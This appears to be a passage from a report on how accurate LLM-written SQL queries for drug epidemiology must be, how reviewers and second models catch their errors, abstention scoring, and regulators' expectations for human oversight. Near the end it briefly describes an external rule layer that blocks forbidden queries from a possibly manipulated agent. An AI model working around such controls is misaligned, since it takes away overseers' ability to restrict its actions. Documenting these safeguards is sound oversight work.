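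### Asking a second model

A model can review a query in seconds and without fatigue. *NL2SQL-BUGs* (2025) tested six models on 2,018 queries, almost exactly half of them wrong. The models caught 67% to 87% of the wrong queries, but they also flagged 14% to 39% of the correct ones as wrong.

False alarms matter more when errors are rare. GPT-4o caught 85% of the wrong queries but also flagged 31.5% of the correct ones. At those rates, if 50 of a department's 1,000 queries were wrong, it would flag about 43 wrong queries and 299 correct ones. Staff would have to check 342 queries to find the 43, and seven errors would pass unflagged. Staff would still be checking only about a third of the queries, but this helps only if they recognise the real errors among them.

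The models often missed the kinds of mistakes in the drug X example. When asked to name the fault, they identified a problem with DISTINCT in at most 7% of cases. They named a missing condition in 36% to 71% of cases if the question had stated the condition, but in at most 14% if the question had only implied it. A model that didn't name the fault may still have called the query wrong for another reason. A second model is therefore much more likely to notice a missing condition if the request is for "people who start drug X, with no record of it in the previous 365 days" than if it is for "users of drug X".

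Some specialised reviewers combine a model with other checks. *ErrorLLM* (2026) pairs a model trained to detect faults in SQL with fixed rules that check each query against the structure of the database. *SQLens* (2025) combines a model's judgement with signals from the database, on the grounds that the signals are better for finding structural faults and wrong values, and the model is better for finding faulty logic.

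Letting the reviewing model rewrite queries is riskier than using it only to flag likely errors. In one of *ErrorLLM*'s comparisons, a good query-writing system was 71.4% accurate. After a general-purpose model tried to correct its queries, accuracy fell to 61.3%, because the model changed many that had been right. When the trained detector passed on only the queries it flagged for correction, accuracy rose slightly, to 72.3%. The detector helped a weaker system more, raising its accuracy from 55.9% to 66.2%.

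The six models in *NL2SQL-BUGs* date from early 2025 or before, and current ones are probably better reviewers. But they will also be reviewing better queries, whose remaining errors are likely to be hard to find, and a model may miss an error for the same reason that the model that wrote the query made it.

### The checks applied to drug X

The table applies each check to the two faulty queries and to the comparison with drug Y that ignored severity. The entries follow from how the checks work and are not test results.

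| Check | Counts stays (3.9%) | Includes earlier users (2.5%) | Ignores severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code against plan | Yes | Yes, if the plan states the look-back | No |
| Second programmer | Yes, barring the same slip | Yes, if the plan states the look-back | No |
| Second run of the same model | Perhaps | Unlikely if the request is vague | No |
| Three test patients | Yes | Yes | No |
| Counts at each step | No | Yes, if an earlier count exists | No |
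| Negative controls | No | No | Probably, with well-chosen controls |
| Twenty patient profiles | No | Almost certainly | Perhaps, if they show severity |
| Step-by-step explanation | Perhaps | Perhaps | No |
| Second model | Perhaps | More likely if the request states the look-back | Perhaps |

Reviewing twenty patient profiles cannot reveal that a query counts hospital stays instead of patients, because every patient in the cohort belongs there and only the final count is wrong. Comparing the code with the plan line by line easily finds that mistake, but it does not reveal that the plan itself ignores disease severity. A company comparing two drugs therefore needs at least one check on the code and one on the design.

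### Does checking use up the time saved?

Wu and colleagues argue that a verification "time-tax" significantly offsets the gain in speed, although they did not measure it. Ipeirotis and Zheng recorded times and found that their query writer saved people about three and a half minutes per question, after allowing for whatever checking they did. Checking with a second program or a set of patient profiles would take many times longer than that.

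But the comparison is unfair if nobody checks the hand-written query. In the same experiment, people who wrote their own SQL got more than a third of the questions wrong. Trials units double-program even qualified statisticians' work, and a company that already reviews its analysts' code to that standard would add little work by reviewing a model's. The objection is strongest where people used to trust their own queries. A reviewer also has to work out what each line is for, which the author already knows.

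Some checks also take much less time or money than others. People using SQLucid took about a minute and a half per question, including checking and correcting. GPT-4 processed a patient profile in about 13 seconds for less than four cents. Test patients and code lists take time to prepare, but an analyst can reuse them for the next question about the same drug.

Gamble and colleagues propose matching the amount of checking to the risk, judged by how likely an error is, how much harm it would do and how easily somebody would notice it. Trials units already do something similar. In the survey, 97% of them routinely validated the programs for a trial's final analysis, and 57% did so for interim analyses.

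## How accurate must a system be before its output can go unchecked?

In 2024, Ziletti and D'Ambrosi's best model answered 77.5% of questions correctly, and they judged that language models were not accurate enough for unsupervised use. They did not say what accuracy would be enough. The required accuracy varies by use because it depends on what a wrong result costs, what a review costs and how many errors reviewers catch. With the invented costs below, a rough count could go unchecked at 60% accuracy, while a result used for an expensive decision would need 99%.

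It is also hard to prove that a system is 99% accurate. Doing so requires about 300 test questions answered without an error, nearly three times the number in Bayer's collection of routine questions.

### Errors left after review

Let a be the system's accuracy and d the reviewers' catch rate. The system gets a share 1 − a of its answers wrong, and reviewers miss a share 1 − d of those. This gives the residual-error rule:

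residual error = (1 − a)(1 − d)

If a system is 77.5% accurate and reviewers catch half of its errors, 11.25% of all answers are still wrong (0.225 × 0.5). To reduce that to 1%, reviewers would have to catch about 95.6% of the errors (1 − 0.01/0.225). The table also shows a catch rate of 39%, the share of silent defects that the Python users fixed.

| Accuracy | Wrong with no review | Wrong if reviewers catch 39% | Wrong if reviewers catch 50% | Catch rate needed to reach 1% |
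|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77.5% (Bayer, 2024) | 22.5% | 13.7% | 11.3% | 95.6% |
| 84% (best agent, trap questions) | 16% | 9.8% | 8.0% | 93.8% |
| 95.6% (routine questions, 2026) | 4.4% | 2.7% | 2.2% | 77.3% |
| 99% | 1% | 0.6% | 0.5% | none |

If a company can tolerate a share r of wrong results, an unchecked system needs an accuracy of at least 1 − r. If reviewers catch a share d of the errors, the system needs an accuracy of at least 1 − r/(1 − d). For a limit of 1%, that is 99% without review and 98% with reviewers who catch half of the errors, so review of that quality does little to make up for an inaccurate system.

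### When a review costs more than it saves

The residual-error rule ignores the price of reviewing. Let c be the cost of one review and L the loss from using one wrong result. Without review, the average loss per answer is (1 − a)L. With review, it is c + (1 − a)(1 − d)L. Skipping the review is cheaper when (1 − a)dL is less than c, which gives the break-even rule:

skip the review only if a > 1 − c/(dL)

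Suppose a review costs $100 and reviewers catch half of the errors. If a wrong count wastes $20,000 by leading a company to open trial sites in hospitals with too few patients, the threshold is 1 − 100/10,000, or 99%. If a wrong count wastes only $500 of a colleague's time, the threshold is 1 − 100/250, or 60%.

Both rules assume that reviewers correctly repair every error they catch and never spoil a right answer. If they spoil a share s of the right answers, the residual error grows by a × s. At 95.6% accuracy, reviewers who catch half of the errors but spoil 1% of the right answers leave about 3.2% of answers wrong instead of 2.2%. At 99% accuracy, the same reviewers would add more errors than they remove, since they would correct 0.5% of the answers and spoil almost 1%.

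The break-even rule can also mislead, because worse reviewers lower the threshold. If they catch only 10% of the errors, the threshold for the $20,000 decision drops from 99% to 95%, and a system with 96% accuracy passes even though its output is no safer than before. It still gives a wrong result 4% of the time, at an average loss of $800 per answer. A $100 review that prevents only $80 of that loss wastes money, but this is a reason to find a better check or to keep the system away from such decisions.

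The rule is also only as reliable as the estimate of L, which is hard to make when a wrong result could harm patients. In that case a company would do better to set a limit on residual error before considering the cost of review.

### The option of not answering

Instead of answering every question, the system could decline the ones it is likely to get wrong, which is called abstention. *Overview of the EHRSQL 2024 Shared Task on Reliable Text-to-SQL Modeling* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition that rewarded abstention. The questions came from a poll of more than 200 staff at a South Korean university hospital, and the systems had to answer them from the records of 100 patients. Of the 1,167 test questions, 233 had no answer in the database, for instance because they asked about a column that did not exist.

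The organisers marked each response with a reliability score, in which N is the penalty for a mistake:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question the database can answer | +1 | −N | 0 |
| Question the database cannot answer | not possible | −N | +1 |

If an answer has a probability p of being right, giving it earns p − N(1 − p) points on average. Declining an answerable question earns nothing, so answering raises the expected score only if p is greater than N/(1 + N). The competition's main ranking used a penalty of N = 10, so the threshold was 10/11, or 90.9%. In a company, N is the loss from a wrong answer divided by the gain from a right one. If a right answer is worth $2,000 and a wrong one costs $20,000, N is 10.

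*Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (Song, Ward and colleagues, 2026) traces this threshold to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow and refines it. If the database cannot answer the question with probability e, declining earns e points on average, and the threshold rises to (N + e)/(1 + N). With a penalty of 10 and a one-in-five chance that the question is unanswerable, the system should answer only if its confidence is at least 92.7%.

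Eight teams completed the competition. The number of wrong answers in the last column follows from the gap between each team's two scores.

| Team | Score without penalty | Score with a penalty of 10 | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LG AI Research & KAIST | 88.2 | 81.3 | 8 |
| PromptMind | 82.6 | 74.9 | 9 |
| ProbGate | 81.9 | 74.2 | 9 |
| KU-DMIS | 72.1 | 59.2 | 15 |
| AIRI NLP | 68.9 | 44.0 | 29 |
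| LTRC-IIITH | 66.8 | 43.7 | 27 |
| Saama Technologies | 53.2 | 36.1 | 20 |
| Project PRIMUS | 14.1 | −713.4 | 849 |
| Declining every question | 20.0 | 20.0 | 0 |

The winning system declined 130 of the 934 answerable questions, or about one in seven, leaving them to somebody else. About 1% of its roughly 800 answers were wrong, so a 2024 system had already come close to a 1% error limit. PromptMind did almost as well by simply putting each question to three models and answering only if all three agreed.

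The organisers also calculated the score with a penalty of 1,167, the number of questions in the test, so that a single mistake outweighed the rest of the test. Every team scored far below zero. With a penalty of 10, seven of the eight teams had positive scores and scored higher than a system that declined every question. Moeller-Grell and colleagues cite the competition as evidence that leading models could not achieve positive scores under clinical safety constraints, but that is true only with the extreme penalty of 1,167.

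The competition was easier than a company's daily work in some ways. Teams had seen 100 of the 134 types of answerable question in their training data. Some of the success came from training a model further on provisional labels for the test questions, and Lee and colleagues warn that this may not carry over to a live system.

### Can a system tell which of its answers are wrong?

Abstention works only if the system has a usable estimate of p. Its estimates are calibrated if, among the answers it gives a 90% chance of being right, about 90% are right.

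The most convenient signs that an answer is right are unreliable. Richardson (2026), in *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?*, compared several such signs on 800 difficult questions about general databases. Whether a query ran and returned rows had no bearing on whether it was right. The model's stated confidence was little better. After reviewing and revising its own queries, GPT-4o-mini expressed at least 90% confidence in 99% of them, but only 47% were right.

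The best estimate in Richardson's comparison came from asking two models from different companies to judge each query. Using their combined judgement, the system could answer 27% of the questions with an error rate of 24%. That is well below the original error rate of 55%, but it is still far above 1%, and it leaves 73% of the questions unanswered.

Song and colleagues took a different approach. They trained two small classifiers to read an agent's log, including its queries, the results and any error messages, and to estimate whether the answer would be right. They tested the method on about 2,100 questions about intensive-care records. For GPT-4o-mini, raising the penalty for mistakes had this effect:

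| Penalty N | Required confidence | Questions answered | Accuracy of those answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No abstention layer | none | 84% | 48% |
| 1 | 50% | 38% | 73% |
| 4 | 80% | 17% | 86% |
| 9 | 90% | 3% | 95% |

The confidence estimates were fairly trustworthy, since accuracy was above the required level in every row. But the agent produced so few reliable answers that the system answered almost no questions at the highest penalty. The larger GPT-4o had the same problem, and its estimated confidence was above 90% on only three questions.

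Some of this loss is unavoidable. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) gives (μ − α)/(1 − α) as the smallest share of questions a system must decline to lower its error rate from μ to α. This minimum assumes that the system declines only questions it would have got wrong. A system with 77.5% accuracy must decline at least 21.7% of questions to reach a 1% error rate, and a system with 95.6% accuracy must decline at least 3.4%. Real systems also decline questions they would have got right. In the test by Song and colleagues, GPT-4o's error rate fell from 46% to 31% at the lowest penalty. By the formula, this drop required giving up at least 22% of its answers, but GPT-4o gave up about 35%.

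Most of these figures come from older models. Newer models get more answers right, but their remaining mistakes are harder to spot. The classifiers were best at judging the two weak agents whose logs were full of errors, and Song and colleagues suggest that the signal may weaken as agents improve and their failures become less obvious.

Results from newer models support this. In *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026), GPT-5.1 answered each of 1,034 questions five times. The system showed an answer without a warning only if at least four of the five results agreed and automatic checks found no fault. Those answers were 95.7% accurate, compared with 92.6% for all answers, so their error rate was still more than half the overall rate.

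Agreement among repeated answers cannot reveal that the model misreads a question the same way every time. Venkat and Anjali give an illustrative example in which a user asks how many sites in one state hold a certain chemical. The obvious query looks for the state in the location column and returns 2, and repeated attempts would probably all give that answer. The right answer is 213, because staff stopped filling in that column years ago and now record the state in the site's identifier.

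In a 2026 test of routine epidemiological questions, Ziletti and D'Ambrosi used software that wrote several interpretations of each question and answered each interpretation several times. Widely differing interpretations suggest that the user should clarify the question, and differing answers to the same interpretation suggest that a person should review the query. The error rate was 1.5% in the quarter of answers with little variation of either kind and 8.9% in the quarter with much variation of both kinds. The latter group contained 51% of all the errors.

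A company could therefore review only the riskiest quarter of answers. Perfect reviewers would reduce the overall error rate from 4.4% to 2.2%, but reviewers who catch 39% of errors would reduce it only to 3.5%. Ziletti and D'Ambrosi consider the method not yet sufficient for "fully automated triage". It is more useful for deciding which answers a limited number of reviewers should check first, since the riskiest quarter contains twice as many errors as a random quarter.

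### Many steps in one analysis

Accuracy on a single query is a poor guide to the accuracy of an analysis with many steps. If each of ten steps has a 95% chance of being right, and errors at different steps are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Raising that chance to 90% requires each step to be about 99% reliable, and raising it to 99% requires about 99.9%.

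Errors at different steps may not be independent. If all the errors fell in the same few runs, the share of runs without an error could be as high as 95%, and if no two errors fell in the same run, it would be 50%. Agents also correct some of their own mistakes, and many of their steps only look something up. The agents that rebuilt published hospital studies averaged between 24 and 80 steps, but treating every step as a separate chance to ruin the result would be too pessimistic.

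If someone catches and repairs half of the errors after each of the ten steps, before they affect the next one, the reliability of each step rises from 95% to 97.5%, and the chance that all ten are correct rises from 60% to 78%. This is a reason to review the code list and the cohort before the agent fits a regression.

The same arithmetic applies to a report with many numbers. If each of 20 figures has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is only 82%.

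### How many test questions are enough?

If a system's true error rate were 1%, its chance of answering all n questions in a test correctly would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% when n reaches 299. About 300 error-free answers therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is no higher than 1%. For any error-free test, the upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of questions. Supporting the same 1% claim takes 473 questions if the system makes one mistake and 628 if it makes two.

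By this measure, some perfect scores are weak evidence. Gemini 3 Pro's perfect scores on Bayer's 109 routine questions are compatible with an error rate of up to 2.7%. FastOMOP declined all 20 questions that its developers wrote to be unanswerable, which is compatible with failing to decline up to 14% of such questions. These 20 also had nothing to do with the database, so they were probably easier to recognise as unanswerable than a question about a missing column.

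A good system can also fail a strict test. If its true error rate is 0.5%, half the permitted level, it still has a 78% chance of making at least one mistake in 300 questions. To give such a system a fair chance of passing, a company needs a much longer test.

The calculation assumes that the questions are a random sample of those people will ask. Three hundred variations on 50 templates do not count as 300 separate questions, because a model that misinterprets one template will probably get all its variations wrong. Questions from experts who state the look-back period are also a poor substitute for questions from colleagues who have never heard of it.

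### What the test counts as right

An accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing how the answers were marked. In part of their study, Song and colleagues marked the same answers in two ways. They found that 34.6% were right when answers had to match the reference result exactly, and 59.9% when a language model could also accept equivalent results, such as 90 instead of 90.0. Neither figure is exact, because when two people rechecked a sample of the disputed answers, the model's marks matched theirs on only 74% of the answers they agreed on.

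An accuracy test with a wide tolerance can miss errors that matter. Bayer's 2024 test accepted any answer within 10% of the reference. An error of that size may make no difference to a trial planner who gets a count of 9,000 patients instead of 10,000, but it may matter a great deal in a safety comparison. Suppose the true risk of hospitalization is 3.0% with both drug X and a competitor, and the system reports 3.3% for one and 2.7% for the other. Both answers pass, but together they show a 22% excess risk that does not exist. The tolerance should therefore be no wider than the error that is acceptable for the intended use.

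Faulty marking also undermines formal guarantees. Conformal risk control uses a set of marked questions to choose a confidence threshold, so that the share of future questions answered wrongly stays, on average, below a chosen limit. In *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) applied this method to general databases with a limit of 10%. Two SQL experts, who judged the answers without seeing the automatic marks, found that one model had answered 20.0% of questions wrongly and another 17.2%.

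The automatic marking accepted any query that returned the same result as the reference query on one database, and two queries with different meanings can do that by chance. The reference queries were also faulty for an estimated 17.5% of the 508 questions. Nobody can demonstrate a 1% error rate with a test like that, however many questions it contains.

### Averages that hide weak spots

A system can meet a threshold on average and fall far short on the questions a particular department asks. FastOMOP's poor result on single-drug questions in Lancashire is one example. On the American hospital's records, its accuracy was 84% overall, 94.7% on questions about patients with two conditions, and 58.9% on questions about patients taking two drugs. A drug company presumably asks about drugs more often than a hospital does, so it would see worse results than the overall figure suggests.

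Both threshold rules should therefore use the accuracy for the type of question at hand. This requires more testing, since showing that the error rate is at most 1% for each of five question types takes about 1,500 error-free answers in total. Accuracy figures based on few questions are also imprecise. FastOMOP's 50% for single-drug questions in Lancashire comes from only 30 questions, so the true figure could be from about 31% to 69%.

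A company could save effort by approving only some types of question for unsupervised use. The system would then have to recognise each question's type, and a mistake would send a difficult question through without review.

### Do human analysts meet the same standard?

One objection to a 99% threshold is that people do not reach it either. Replacing an unchecked analyst who is 90% accurate with an unchecked system that is 95% accurate would halve the share of wrong results, but a 99% threshold would prevent the replacement.

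The experiment in which nine teams tried to rebuild one published cohort gives this objection some support. Ostropolets and colleagues divided 54 people among the teams, each with at least one specialist in the data and one epidemiologist or clinician. The teams had the codes, the published paper and a full day. To measure agreement, the researchers divided the number of patients in both the team's cohort and the original by the number in at least one of them, so a perfect match would score 100%. The best team scored 35.4% and the worst scored 0%, results that would get a language model rejected at its first trial.

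But the experiment mostly measured how much a written description leaves open. One entry rule required "at least one inpatient or two outpatient encounters" with both diabetes and a lung disease. The teams disagreed about whether a single visit had to involve both diseases, whether a prescription counted by itself or only as part of a visit, and whether the day the patient started the drug counted. Ostropolets and colleagues blame the text, not the investigators' skill. A company analyst can usually ask whoever wrote the request what it means, but the teams could not. The experiment also covered only one study, and the time limit may have affected the results.

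People do much better when the task is clearer. In *The reliability of replications*, even the teams without the original code reproduced the direction and significance of about nine results in ten. The two expert analysts in the BiomedSQL test scored 90%, while the SQL users who wrote queries by hand got 64% right. These figures don't establish a single human baseline, and none comes from analysts answering their own company's routine questions.

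When software that answers in seconds replaces an analyst, people tend to ask more questions, so the number of wrong answers can rise even if the error rate falls. If a department goes from asking 100 questions a year with 10% of the answers wrong to asking 1,000 with 5% wrong, its wrong answers rise from 10 to 50 a year. A system can also repeat one misunderstanding in every answer where it matters, while different analysts are more likely to make different mistakes.

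A company could find its own baseline by giving its analysts a sample of the test questions, with the same information and marking rule as the system. If the system proved more accurate, that would be a good reason to prefer it to an unchecked analyst, but its output might still need review, because the break-even rule applies to people too. If a review costs $100 and catches half of the errors, and a wrong result loses the company $20,000, review is worthwhile whenever accuracy is below 99%. The company should therefore already be checking the work of an analyst who is right 90% of the time.

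## What do regulators expect for different uses of the results?

Regulators expect more checking where a wrong result could do more harm, but none of the main American, European and international texts sets a minimum accuracy. The FDA and its European counterpart have asked companies to assess people and AI systems together, but neither has said what share of errors they should catch. These texts are all advice except the EU AI Act, which is binding, but its rules on human oversight probably don't apply to most epidemiological analyses.

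### The US credibility framework

The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) is a nonbinding draft guidance. It was still a draft in October 2026, according to *FDA AI Credibility Framework* (2026), a guide by the vendor IntuitionLabs. Bilodeau reported in July, in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (2026), that the FDA had lost its commissioner and its chief AI officer, which may delay a final version. The acting commissioner said that AI remained a top priority.

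The FDA's draft covers AI that produces information to support decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. This can include epidemiology, since the FDA's examples include analyzing real-world data and evaluating side-effect reports. The draft excludes drug discovery. It also excludes internal work, such as allocating resources, that doesn't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study. FDA officials see a growing number of submissions that use both AI and real-world evidence, according to *DIA*, a conference report from RAPS, a professional society.

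The framework has seven steps. A company defines the question, defines the AI model's role in answering it, rates the risk, plans how to test the model, carries out the plan, reports the results and decides whether the model is good enough. The risk rating determines how demanding the later steps should be. It combines two factors:

- Model influence is how much the AI's output contributes to the answer, compared with other evidence.
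- Decision consequence is how serious the harm from a wrong decision would be, and how likely.

The FDA gives two hypothetical examples. In the first, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a model alone determines which trial participants can go home after a dose without being monitored in hospital. The model's influence and the consequence of a wrong decision are both high, so the risk is high. In the second, a camera system checks whether vials contain the right volume of a drug. The consequence is high because a wrong volume could lead to medication errors, but the system's influence is low because the manufacturer also measures a sample of vials from every batch. The overall risk is therefore medium.

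In the vial example, a separate measurement lowers the risk, not a person looking at the camera's result and agreeing with it. By the same reasoning, a second, independently written program should lower the influence of a generated query. A colleague who reads "3.9%" and finds it plausible adds almost no evidence. However, the FDA does not discuss this case, and it lets companies respond to risk with "appropriate controls", which could include a reviewer.

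Some of the documentation the FDA may request, such as details of the training data and settings, applies to models that a company trained itself. A company that uses a commercial language model will not have most of this information, but it can describe how it verifies that code is free of errors, which the draft also requests.

### Three uses

The FDA's examples are a long way from database research, so the ratings in this table are an interpretation:

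| Use of the result | Model influence | Decision consequence | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal count of patients eligible for a trial | High, if it is the only source | Low for patients | Medium at most, and usually outside the framework |
| Background rate in a safety assessment | Depends on the other evidence | High | Medium to high |
| Comparison of two drugs in a submission | High, if it is the main evidence | High | High |

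A wrong internal count may cost the company money, but that is not the FDA's concern. The count would matter to the FDA if the company used it to justify looser entry rules that admitted frailer patients.

The **background rate** is how often an event occurs in similar people who do not take the drug. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 12 of a drug's 10,000 users develop a liver disease within a year. If the true background rate is 4 new cases per 10,000 people a year, the drug's users have three times the expected number. But if a query written by a language model also counts people who already had the disease, it might return a rate of 10 per 10,000. The 12 cases would then look unremarkable, and the safety team may stop investigating.

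Outsiders may never see that query. The FDA notes that companies generally keep documents about their procedures for monitoring approved drugs and show them on request, for example during an inspection. The company remains responsible for its safety duties whatever technology it uses.

If a company asks the FDA to approve a new use for a drug mainly because of a hazard ratio generated by a language model, the model's influence and the consequences of a wrong decision are both high. The FDA may then request all the documentation described in its draft guidance, and it expects stricter performance criteria than for a low-risk model. If a randomised trial supports the same conclusion, the model has less influence and the risk may be only medium. The FDA strongly encourages companies to discuss the risk rating and the test plan with it before they start.

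### The European Medicines Agency

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) evaluates medicines for the EU. Its *Reflection paper on the use of AI in the medicinal product lifecycle* (2024) is a final text that sets out the agency's thinking, but it is not a law. It covers every model developed through machine learning, including language models.

The EMA uses "high patient risk" where errors could affect safety, and "high regulatory impact" where the output could substantially affect a regulator's decision. The EMA chose these terms to avoid confusion with "high-risk" in the AI Act, according to GaBI Online's *European position paper on AI in medicinal product lifecycle*. An internal count would normally have neither, a background rate could have high patient risk, and a comparison in a submission could have both.

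The strictest rules apply to pivotal trials, the large late-stage trials on which approval depends. The company must finalize the analysis plan, the data processing and the models before it sees the results. If it makes an unplanned change afterwards, the EMA no longer accepts the analysis as confirmatory evidence. The same rules may apply to studies that the EMA requires as a condition of approval, and these studies may well use health records.

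These rules conflict with how agents work. On Bayer's trap questions, the agents that did best could inspect the data and rewrite their queries, which a fixed plan would not allow. Companies also cannot freeze a commercial model that its developer may withdraw. One solution would be to let the agent develop its script on synthetic or older data, have people check the script, and then run it unchanged on the study data. The script would still work the same way after the model is withdrawn.

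If a company uses another firm's model where the patient risk or regulatory impact is high, the EMA also expects the model's developer to have provided details of its development through a formal procedure for the specific use. This expectation is harder to meet because a general-purpose language model was not developed for any one epidemiological study. It is unclear whether the EMA would apply it to a model that only drafts code, which people then check.

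The EMA is preparing more specific European guidance on AI. It plans a public consultation on guidance for AI in drug safety monitoring in the second quarter of 2027, according to the *Final Minutes* (2026) of a June meeting of its data steering group. In early results from a survey about that guidance, regulators and companies identified human oversight as the most critical topic. The EMA (2026) also aims to complete guidance on AI in clinical development in 2027.

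According to an annual report described in the same minutes, 30% of the EMA's studies of real-world data directly supported regulatory decisions.

### Drug safety experts and health technology assessment

The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) brings together regulators, companies and academics to write recommendations on drug safety. Its working group on AI in pharmacovigilance distinguishes three levels of human involvement. With a human in the loop, a person takes part in each decision. With a human on the loop, the system works by itself while a person monitors it and can step in. With a human in command, people decide whether and how to use the system and oversee its wider effects.

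The grades describe a person's role, not how well they perform it, so a reviewer who glances at the final percentage is "in the loop" just as one who compares the query with the analysis plan is. CIOMS recommends choosing the grade according to risk, so calculating a background rate would normally need closer human involvement than sorting duplicate reports. The recommendations are not binding and do not cover trial planning or submissions to insurers.

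Health technology assessment bodies, such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) in England, advise health services on whether a treatment is worth its price. NICE's 2024 position statement on AI covers the evidence that companies submit, including analyses of real-world data. Under it, companies should say where they used AI, explain why it was appropriate and describe how they dealt with the risks. NICE wants AI to assist people, not replace them, and expects a capable and informed person to be involved.

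A company that sends NICE a comparison of two drugs written by a language model should disclose what the model did and be able to explain the method. NICE does not set a minimum accuracy or ask what share of errors the reviewer catches.

### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act concerns human oversight of high-risk systems. Providers must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can:

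- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or reverse the output, or stop the system.

Under Article 26, organisations that use a high-risk system must also choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider must state in the instructions, but gives no number.

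These duties probably do not apply to any of the three uses. A system is high-risk if it is one of certain regulated products, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment. It can also be high-risk because its purpose is on a list in the Act, which includes setting the price of a person's health insurance and prioritising emergency patients, but not counting patients or comparing drugs across a population. That could change if a company used the same software for decisions about individuals. Using it to price health insurance would be on the list, and software that helps to choose a patient's treatment may be a medical device.

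The Act also exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A query-writing tool that a drug company builds only for its research may qualify. A general-purpose chatbot is not exempt even when an epidemiologist uses it for research, because its developer made it for many purposes. A tool for routine safety monitoring is a doubtful case, because companies do that monitoring to meet a legal duty. The exemption does not remove duties under medicines or data protection law.

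The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to begin in August 2026 for the listed uses, but the European Commission proposed a delay as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. In June 2026, the EMA group asked Commission staff to report on what the final text would mean for medicines.

### Having a reviewer and showing that review works

A company can easily meet a requirement to have a reviewer by naming a qualified person, training them and keeping their signature for each analysis, and regulators can easily check that it has done so. But a signature does not show how many errors the reviewer misses. Most of the Python users who left a silent defect in place would presumably have signed off on the code.

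A company required to show that its review works would have to test it. Suppose it mixes 50 wrong queries with correct ones, and its reviewers catch 30 of the wrong ones. That is a catch rate of 60%, though allowing for chance, the true rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 72%. This estimate applies only to errors like the ones in the test.

The FDA comes close to asking for such a test. It says that when a person works with the model, the company's evaluation should "consider the performance of the human-AI team", not just the model. The FDA also wants a confidence interval with every performance estimate. *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development* (2026), which the FDA wrote with the EMA, calls for assessments of "the complete system including human-AI interactions".

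A company could satisfy these requests without reporting a catch rate, for example by measuring the accuracy of the results after review. This would still be more informative than testing the model alone, and it would reveal cases where people do worse with AI than without it, as may have happened with the SQL users who had a query writer.

The AI Act is less demanding on this point. Article 14 addresses whether overseers can notice problems but does not specify how often they must succeed. It names automation bias as a danger, but awareness may not be enough to prevent it, since the business staff missed serious flaws despite warnings.

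### Should the rules be stricter?

Flexible rules suit this work because the consequences of an error vary so much. A single accuracy threshold would be too strict for a rough count or too lax for a decision about a drug's safety. It would also become outdated quickly as models improve, and companies could meet it by choosing easy questions or marking answers leniently.

In notes of a February meeting with industry, the EMA (2026) cautioned that "very detailed rules may not be feasible" because many issues depend on context. It added that companies are ultimately responsible. The European drug industry's federation, EFPIA, also favours rules that depend on risk and context and do not duplicate one another.

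The main weakness of this approach is that companies rate their own risks. A company that wants to save time has a reason to call a use low-risk, and an inspector has no agreed figure to challenge that rating with. The FDA can question the risk rating before deciding on a submission, but if the result is a background rate in an internal file, the agency may not learn of the rating until an inspection, if at all.

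Vague rules can also burden careful companies. At the June meeting with the EMA, industry representatives asked for practical guidance on validation, documentation and oversight. A firm with a large regulatory department can work out what "proportionate" means, but a small one may check too little or avoid useful tools.

The objections to a universal accuracy threshold do not apply to a requirement to measure how well reviewers catch errors. Wherever a result affects patient safety or a submission, regulators could require companies to test their reviewers on realistic errors and report the share caught, with its confidence interval. The acceptable share could still vary with the use. The tests would take time and money, and companies would need to keep them realistic as models changed. But regulators already accept human review as a safeguard in these cases, and without these tests neither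 they nor the company can tell how much the review reduces the risk.

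## How can a running system be monitored?

Monitoring a system means collecting evidence over months about how often its released results are wrong and whether that share is changing, whereas a check covers only one analysis. The system can get worse even if nobody at the company has changed it, because the provider may have updated the model or the people who supply the data may have changed how they record something. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026) gives the example of a database column that went out of use last quarter, which can make a previously correct query return wrong results without warning.

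Most published monitoring methods are only proposals. Researchers have tested fixed rules, repeated test questions and planted errors, but mostly outside epidemiology. A search for monitoring accounts published by drug companies and data firms in 2025 and 2026 found none that gave an error rate for released work.

### Fixed rules and a full record

FastOMOP, a system by Moeller-Grell and colleagues, enforces fixed rules outside the language model. An agent cannot access the database directly, so it sends each query to a separate program, which checks the query against lists of permitted and forbidden operations and the institution's data access policy. If the query breaks a rule, it never reaches the database and the user gets an error message. Because the program is separate, an agent that makes a mistake or has been manipulated cannot override the rules.

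The developers tried 20 forbidden requests, such as deleting the patient table or listing everyone's name and date of birth, and the program blocked them all. They acknowledge that 20 requests are too few to show how well the rules would withstand a systematic attack.

These rules stop forbidden queries but don't catch permitted queries that are wrong. FastOMOP still failed to answer 6% to 16% of legitimate questions correctly, depending on the dataset. The drug X query without DISTINCT would pass because it only reads permitted tables and returns two counts. Moeller-Grell and colleagues conclude that the reliability gap comes from the architecture around the model rather than the model's ability. Their test supports this for forbidden operations, but not for wrong answers.

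Rules can also cover what a query means. In *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy*, simpler systems answered only 27.5% to 30% of the business questions correctly, and most of the improvement came from fixed rules and checks, not from a larger model. An epidemiology team could require every percentage of patients to count distinct people, and every query about new users to include a look-back period. These rules would stop both faulty versions of the drug X query, but only because somebody had anticipated both mistakes.

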